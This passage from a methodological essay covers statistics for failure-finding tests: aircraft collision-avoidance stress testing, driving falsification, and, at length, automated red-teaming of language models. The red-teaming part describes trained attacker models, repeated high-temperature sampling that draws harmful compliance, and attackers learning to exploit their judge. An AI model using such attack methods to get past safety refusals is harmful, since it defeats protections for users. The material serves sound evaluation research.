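If all runs have the same budget, a Mann-Whitney test also works, with the censored runs tied for last place. The log-rank test is more useful when runs stop at different times. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) used the log-rank test and restricted means over ten 72-hour runs to compare fuzzers on each bug in *Magma*.

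The log-rank test works best when one tester's chance of success at the next test is always the same multiple of the other's. *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials* warns that it can miss differences between curves that cross. The guided tester that always needs 85 tests is an extreme case, because its curve stays at 100 percent and then drops to zero, while the random tester's curve falls gradually. With 20 runs each and no budget limit, the guided tester's expected number of successes would typically be about 20.7, almost equal to the observed 20, so the test would detect no difference.

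Bland and Altman point out in *The logrank test* that comparing the curves at one chosen time ignores everything before and after it. Plotting both curves shows whether they cross. If they do, which tester is better depends on how long the user can search. The BMJ makes the same point about drugs in its advice on survival analysis.

### Would the failure happen in use?

Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures, but even the most likely failure of a very safe system can be extremely rare. Lee and colleagues describe many of the failures they found as operationally very rare. In some encounters, a pilot initially maneuvered against the instruction from ACAS X. In others, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived toward the other. They consider these sudden maneuvers even rarer than the radar model predicts, because ACAS X warns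 pilots of nearby traffic before it gives instructions, and the simulation left out the effect of those warnings.

The published likelihoods are hard to interpret because they are probability densities rather than probabilities, and a density depends on the units. One near-collision has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring one variable in feet instead of meters would divide the density by 3.28 at every step, and by more than 10²⁰ over 40 seconds. The density of a longer encounter is also a product of more terms, so a 36-second path and a 48-second path are not directly comparable even in the same units.

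The most likely path to a collision may also account for only a small part of the risk. Suppose one path has a probability of 1 in a million, and 1,000 others have a probability of 1 in 100 million each. Together, the others are ten times as likely as the first, but a search for the most likely path would return only the first.

A rare failure can still be worth finding, because one reproducible example can be enough to start repairing a design flaw. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X gave all three pilots instructions to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft stayed at the same height as they converged. The cause was a known weakness in how the system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

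Moss and colleagues also checked their route software against realistic inputs. Their simulator placed waypoints at random, and many failures occurred when two successive waypoints were identical. They then ran 5,000 tests on routes sampled from a navigation database and found no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on such routes is probably below 0.06 percent. The learned search's failures were reportedly 13 times as likely as those found by random simulation, but only under the simulator's model of where waypoints fall.

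### Why more failures do not mean more risk

In the route study, the learned search caused failures in 4,394 of 5,000 episodes, and random simulation caused them in 5. Both tested the same software, so the two failure rates, 88 percent and 0.1 percent, cannot both measure its risk. After about 500 episodes, the learned search began to exploit failures it had already found, and Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures differ only slightly. The count of 4,394 therefore depends on how much of the run the search spent on known failures.

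Estimating risk requires a known sampling distribution. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the usual approach, which is to simulate large numbers of random encounters from a model of real traffic. If a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, this takes billions of simulations. Importance sampling reduces the number by generating dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight:

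weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

Suppose a certain sharp turn occurs in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, but a tester includes it in half of the simulations. Each simulation with the turn has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 200 of 1,000 simulations end in a near-collision, and all 200 include the turn, the raw failure rate is 20 percent, but the weighted estimate is 200 × 0.0002/1,000, or 4 in 100,000.

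Tree search doesn't provide such weights, because it chooses each seed based on earlier results and returns only the best paths. Even the failure rate from random testing depends on the traffic model. In a more dangerous set of 100,000 encounters, ACAS X had near-collisions in 1.9 percent of cases, over 100 times its rate in the 6 million mentioned earlier.

Failure counts from a search can also mislead when used to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS does not, then did the reverse, keeping the ten best paths from each position. They found 28 near-collisions for ACAS X alone and 39 for TCAS alone. They considered the 39 percent higher count for TCAS reassuring, because random simulation also shows ACAS X to be safer.

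Several paths can come from the same starting position, so the position is the better unit of analysis. The 28 paths came from 10 positions and the 39 from 22. Comparing 22 positions with 10 gives a p-value of about 0.05. Comparing 39 paths with 28 would give about 0.22 even if all the paths were independent. Neither ratio estimates the relative risk. In the 6 million random encounters, TCAS had 25 percent more near-collisions than ACAS X, and in the more dangerous set it had more than twice as many.

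### A 2026 driving study without a random baseline

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained an agent to drive a car so that the cars behind it crash while it stays safe. Falsification means searching for a case in which a system breaks a stated requirement. The agent used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that can choose any amount of steering or acceleration. They compared it with cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples maneuvers from a template, keeps the most successful ones and shifts its sampling toward them.

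Each method had four runs of 1,000 simulations in each scenario. The last column is calculated from the published time per simulation:

| Scenario | Method | Failures per 1,000 simulations (standard deviation) | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 527.75 (40.9) | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon | Reinforcement learning | 103.75 (49.2) | 7.3 | 51 |
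| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 117.75 (6.4) | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Reinforcement learning | 154.75 (8.0) | 7.2 | 77 |

With equal numbers of simulations, the learned agent finds more failures in one scenario and cross-entropy search finds more in the other. Both differences are clear even with only four runs per method. None of four values can lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from their average, and the two averages are too far apart for the groups to overlap, so the exact Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.029 in both scenarios. With equal time, cross-entropy search finds more failures in both. The paper doesn't state whether the learned agent's training counted toward its 1,000 simulations.

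Chang and colleagues also conclude that the learned agent's failures are more realistic. One of their measures is the KL divergence between an agent's driving and ordinary driving, which is lower when the two are more alike. On the highway it averaged 0.009 for the learned agent and 0.087 for cross-entropy search, with standard deviations of 0.171 and 0.150 across four runs. The difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates are also doubtful, because a true KL divergence is never negative, and four non-negative values with an average of 0.009 cannot have a standard deviation of 0.171.

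Cross-entropy search is a stronger baseline than random testing, so beating it on the highway is an achievement. But it can't replace a random baseline, because it adapts to the system under test. In the platoon, it caused failures in more than half of its simulations. Running a car that drove at random for the same 1,000 simulations would have shown whether that rate was due to the search or to how easily the platoon crashes.

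## Automated attacks on language models: success rates, repeated attempts and clustered errors

In the aircraft study, random simulation found no failures, but repeating the same request to a language model can be enough to produce one. The model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply the tenth. Repeated sampling is therefore a strong random baseline, and results depend heavily on how many attempts each tester gets.

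Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. In automated red teaming, the testing agent is another language model, usually called the attacker. It receives a harmful request that the system under test (the target) should refuse, and writes a prompt meant to make the target comply. A third model, the judge, classifies the target's reply as a successful or failed attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work or, in many papers, the share of requests for which at least one attempt works.

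Researchers train an attacker by using the judge's verdict as the reward. In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the reward is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is harmful, minus a penalty for prompts that stray too far from ordinary text. An attacker trained this way tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) therefore also rewards prompts for being new, and reports wider coverage with no loss of success. When Yun and colleagues used this method as a baseline, its prompts differed in wording but still clustered in a few categories of harm.

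### A trained attacker against its untrained copy

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker three times, each with a different seed, and compared the trained attackers with the same model before training. The target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

Each training run had 24 updates. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 requests. A successful attack scored 1 and a failed one 0, and the training method compared each score with the others for the same request:

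advantage = (score − group average)/group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the attacker learns to write more prompts like the successful ones. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. After every second update, the target learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava measured success against the original target, so these changes did not affect the comparison.

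The test used 26 requests that were not part of the training. Trained and untrained attackers had eight attempts at each, and the published gains compare their first attempts:

| Training run | Gain in first-attempt success | Net gain in requests, out of 26 | Variety of attacks, compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 points | 21 | 63 percent |
| 2 | 58 points | 15 | 61 percent |
| 3 | 77 points | 20 | 63 percent |

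Even the weakest of the three attackers, run 2, was clearly better than the untrained model. McNemar's test for matched results gives it a p-value of at most 0.004, whatever mix of gains and losses produced its net gain of 15. Across the three training runs, the average gain is 72 points with a standard error of 7. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide because there are only three runs, but it extends from 41 points to the maximum of 100, well above zero.

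Some of the spread between runs probably comes from the test rather than the training. With one attempt per request, chance alone can move a run's gain by about 9 points, and the observed standard deviation across runs is 12 points. Averaging all eight attempts would have reduced this noise.

The last column of the table shows how training reduced the variety of the attackers' prompts. Tava measured how much each attacker's eight prompts for a request differed in meaning, and set the threshold for reduced variety at 75 percent of the untrained level. No run met the full criterion at the first two checks, and all three met it at the last. But the decision to end training came after interim results had fallen below the threshold, so the published intervals for variety are somewhat too optimistic, though the gains in success are too large for this to matter.

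Both attackers were allowed the same number of attempts in the test, but each training run had already used 36,864. Giving the untrained attacker that many more would add about 1,400 attempts for each of the 26 test requests. The comparison therefore favors the trained attacker if the goal is to test 26 requests once. It is fairer if the attacker will be used on thousands of new requests, because there are then few training attempts per request.

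### What extra attempts do to the ranking

A random method that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. A trained attacker that succeeds on 40 percent of its first attempts would look worse than this if a paper reported only the two percentages. The table compares them with equal numbers of attempts, for two kinds of trained attacker:

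| Attempts per request | Random: 1 percent on every request | Trained: 40 percent on every request | Trained: always succeeds on 40 percent of requests, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 5 | 5 percent | 92 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 | 18 percent | over 99.9 percent | 40 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | over 99.9 percent | 40 percent |

The two trained attackers have the same success rate on a single attempt, but one stays ahead of the random method for any number of attempts, while the other falls behind it after 51. An attacker's success over repeated attempts depends on how much its chance of success varies from request to request, so the single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict it.

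Real attackers' successes are partly clustered on easier requests. Early in Tava's training runs, about 4 percent of attempts succeeded. Each group of 16 attempts targeted one request, and about 39 percent of groups contained at least one success. If all requests had been equally easy, about 50 percent of groups would have.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attack methods, allowing each the same number of calls to the target, and found that the ranking of two methods could reverse as that number grew. On one Llama model, a guided method, which uses another language model to revise its prompts, succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests within 5 calls, while random changes to the wording succeeded on 43.5 percent. Within 100 calls, the random method led by 96.0 to 91.5 percent. On GPT-4o, however, the guided method still led after 100 calls, by 85.0 to 54.5 percent. *Concerns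 in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

Some published comparisons are misleading because the methods had different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported 89 percent success for its new method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method sampled 392 replies per request, 8 from each of 49 settings of the target, and counted as successful if the most promising one passed. The older method had one reply per request. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the new method could have had a large lead without being any better.

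Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes replies more random. The model complied at least once with 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88 percent on the same model with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is only a rough comparison, but most of the other methods scored below 60 percent.

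In another experiment by the same team, the single-attempt success rate stayed at around 20 percent at most of the target's temperature settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while others worked less often. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but more requests had some chance of working over repeated attempts. A random baseline therefore needs the same temperature and number of attempts as the trained attacker's test.

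An attacker may also see the target's earlier replies, which independent sampling does not use. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries with and without this feedback, and it succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply. If a trained attacker gets feedback and the baseline doesn't, part of the difference between them comes from the feedback rather than the training.

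### Requests and judges

Attack success rates must measure the same thing to be compared, even when the attempt budgets are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison must meet two conditions. First, the quantities must be comparable in principle, which rules out comparing the success rate for one attempt with the rate for 392. Second, each published rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity, which depends on the requests and the judge.

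Some test sets contain requests that aren't harmful. The 160 requests above were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but they include a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven and clearly not in two. If the target answers such questions, every attacker's success rate rises, including the random baseline's, and a trained attacker has less room to show an advantage.

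Judges make two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies it wrongly counts as harmful. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both have a true rate of 50 percent and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. Working backward from these figures, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one target, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other. Its overall accuracy is the same, but it leans toward "harmful" on the second target. With known error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

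α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30/0.60, or 50 percent, for both targets. The same bias can arise between two attackers, because some attacks confuse the target into writing nonsense, which judges may count as harmful. Researchers should check a sample of replies by hand for each attacker, including the random baseline.

Repeated attempts make a false success on any given request much more likely. If a target never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its replies, and these errors are independent, 100 attempts per request will produce at least one false success on about 63 percent of requests. With a false positive rate of 16 percent, ten attempts would do so on about 83 percent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are real or come from incoherent replies that get past the judge.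 Checking one flagged reply per request by hand would help settle this and takes far less work than checking every attempt.

A trained attacker can also learn to exploit its judge. In Tava's experiment, the same classifier supplied the training reward and scored the test, so some of the gain could come from replies that only this classifier labels harmful. Scoring the test replies with a second judge would show how much of the gain came from such replies.

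*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used different judges for training goals and new goals. On goals from its training, the best attacker succeeded 85 percent of the time and its untrained copy 34 percent, according to a language-model judge. On new goals, scored by separate detection programs, the rates were 29 and 21 percent. The trained attacker's advantage fell from 51 percentage points to 8, but because the goals and the judge changed together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Both attackers scored zero on some of the new goals because their instructions no longer matched what the detector was built to detect.

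### Two thousand attempts can be worth 190

Suppose a researcher tries 100 requests 20 times each, and 30 percent of the 2,000 attempts succeed. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7/2,000), or 1.0 percentage point. But some requests are easier than others, so attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. They form a cluster, like the test runs of one trained highway car.

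The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if every request is equally easy and 1 if each request either always works or never does. With n attempts in total and m per request, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 190. The standard error rises to √(0.3 × 0.7/190), or 3.3 percentage points, more than three times the original figure.

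Extra attempts at the same requests soon stop helping, as the table shows for a success rate of 30 percent and a correlation of 0.5:

| Requests | Attempts per request | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

In practice, researchers don't know the correlation in advance and have to estimate the error from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

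clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score of attempt i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of different attempts at the same request, counting each pair in both orders. If two attempts at a request both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the error grows. When every request has the same number of attempts, calculating one success rate per request and taking the ordinary standard error of those rates gives almost the same result.

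Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Requests can form clusters too. Padmakumar and colleagues tested new goals with 29,400 instructions to the attacker. If these instructions were independent, the standard error would be only 0.27 points, but many of them pursue the same goal, so the goal is the better unit of analysis for a claim about new goals.

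The clustered standard error is right for a claim about requests similar to the 100 in the test. For a claim about exactly those 100 requests, their difficulty is fixed and only the results of the attempts vary by chance, so the standard error is 0.7 points. The simple calculation gives 1.0 points, which is too small for the first claim and too large for the second.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. A lower temperature changes the target's behavior and can turn requests that sometimes work into requests that always work or never work, which increases the variation between requests.

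### Comparing attackers request by request

If two attackers try the same requests, the comparison can cancel out much of the difference in difficulty. The researcher subtracts one attacker's success rate from the other's for each request, then calculates the standard error of these differences. Miller gives an equivalent formula, where r is the correlation between the two attackers' scores:

paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

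Suppose two attackers each have a clustered standard error of 3.3 points, the correlation between their success rates on the same requests is 0.5, and one leads by 8 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points and the p-value is 0.09. With pairing, the standard error is 3.3 points and the p-value is 0.02. Pairing halves the variance in this example without additional attempts. Miller reports a reduction of one third in a similar example with the same correlation, but his formula gives one half.

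Published success rates alone often can't show whether a paired difference is significant. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the random method succeeded on 192 of 200 requests (96.0 percent) and the guided method on 183 (91.5 percent). If the guided method failed on the same 8 requests as the random method, and on 9 others, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004. If the two methods failed on entirely different requests, it gives 0.11. Readers would need the results for each request to know which p-value is closer to the actual one. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates clustered and paired errors from tables of such results.

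Pairing only helps with differences between requests. It doesn't correct for a judge that treats the two attackers differently or for variation between training runs.

### The objection to normal approximations

Miller's confidence intervals rely on the average being roughly normally distributed. The central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees this only for large samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests of language models are too small.

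They simulated thousands of small tests with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal "95 percent" interval did so only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short in small samples. Two other methods came close to 95 percent even with few questions. One is the Wilson interval, where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96:

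(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval, calculated by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and then updating with the data. After S successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S + 1, and the interval covers its middle 95 percent.

The normal interval fails most visibly at the extremes, which are common in safety testing. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), an automated attacker had 0 successes out of 50 against each of two models. The study calls it a reinforcement learning attacker, although it works by making random changes and keeping the best version so far. The table shows this result and two invented ones:

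| Successes | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 to 0 percent | 0 to 7 percent |
| 24 of 26 | 82 to 103 percent | 76 to 98 percent |
| 30 of 100 | 21 to 39 percent | 22 to 40 percent |

The normal interval leaves no uncertainty in the first row and includes impossible values in the second. In the third, the choice of interval makes little difference. Miller assumes a large number of questions, so he and his critics disagree less about the mathematics than about how large real tests are. Tava's experiment used 26 requests, so the critics' objection clearly applies to it.

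For many red-teaming studies, though, ignoring clusters is the bigger mistake. An interval that covers the true value 92.5 percent of the time instead of 95 is about 10 percent too narrow, but ignoring the clusters in the example with 2,000 attempts made the interval less than a third of its proper width. The Wilson interval doesn't solve this, because it also assumes independent attempts. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small samples with clusters, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that allowed each cluster its own success rate came close to 95 percent coverage. A simple precaution is to count each request once, as a success or a failure within a fixed number of attempts, and use the Wilson interval on those counts.

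### What official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical advice in February 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. For attacks, such a model could look like this, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds:

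log(p/(1 − p)) = attacker + request + training run

The regression model treats the request and training-run terms as random, each with its own variance, so it can estimate how much each contributes to the uncertainty. NIST tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression model. The approach relies on more assumptions than a clustered standard error, and with three training runs it could estimate the variance between runs only very roughly.

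This advice is about benchmarks, in which every model answers the same fixed questions. A separate draft on which NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is also about benchmarks. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. The formulas for clusters and pairs still apply to attacks, but these documents don't specify how many attempts a random baseline should get or whether researchers should retrain the attacker.

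### Retraining the attacker or running it again

Studies differ in how they handle repeated training of the attacker. Tava trained three attackers. Yun and colleagues repeated their experiments with three seeds and gave all the reinforcement learning methods the same number of reward queries. For each target they trained against, Padmakumar and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best saved version of the attacker and reported only that version, which hides failed training runs. Some of their runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers when they added a reward for variety.

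Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, three times on ten tasks in which it tried to make a coding agent leak data. They did the same with GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. GPT-5.5 had the same tools and could learn from earlier attempts, so it is a much stronger baseline than random sampling. GPT-Red's three runs all used the same trained model, so they don't show how well an attacker from another training run would perform.

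Retraining GPT-Red would be expensive, since its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. One good attacker is enough to find weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, but a claim that the training method reliably produces good attackers needs more evidence. Some of that evidence could come from training smaller attackers. In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments, attackers trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many targets reduced this problem, and repeating that smaller experiment with ten seeds would show how often the problem still occurs.
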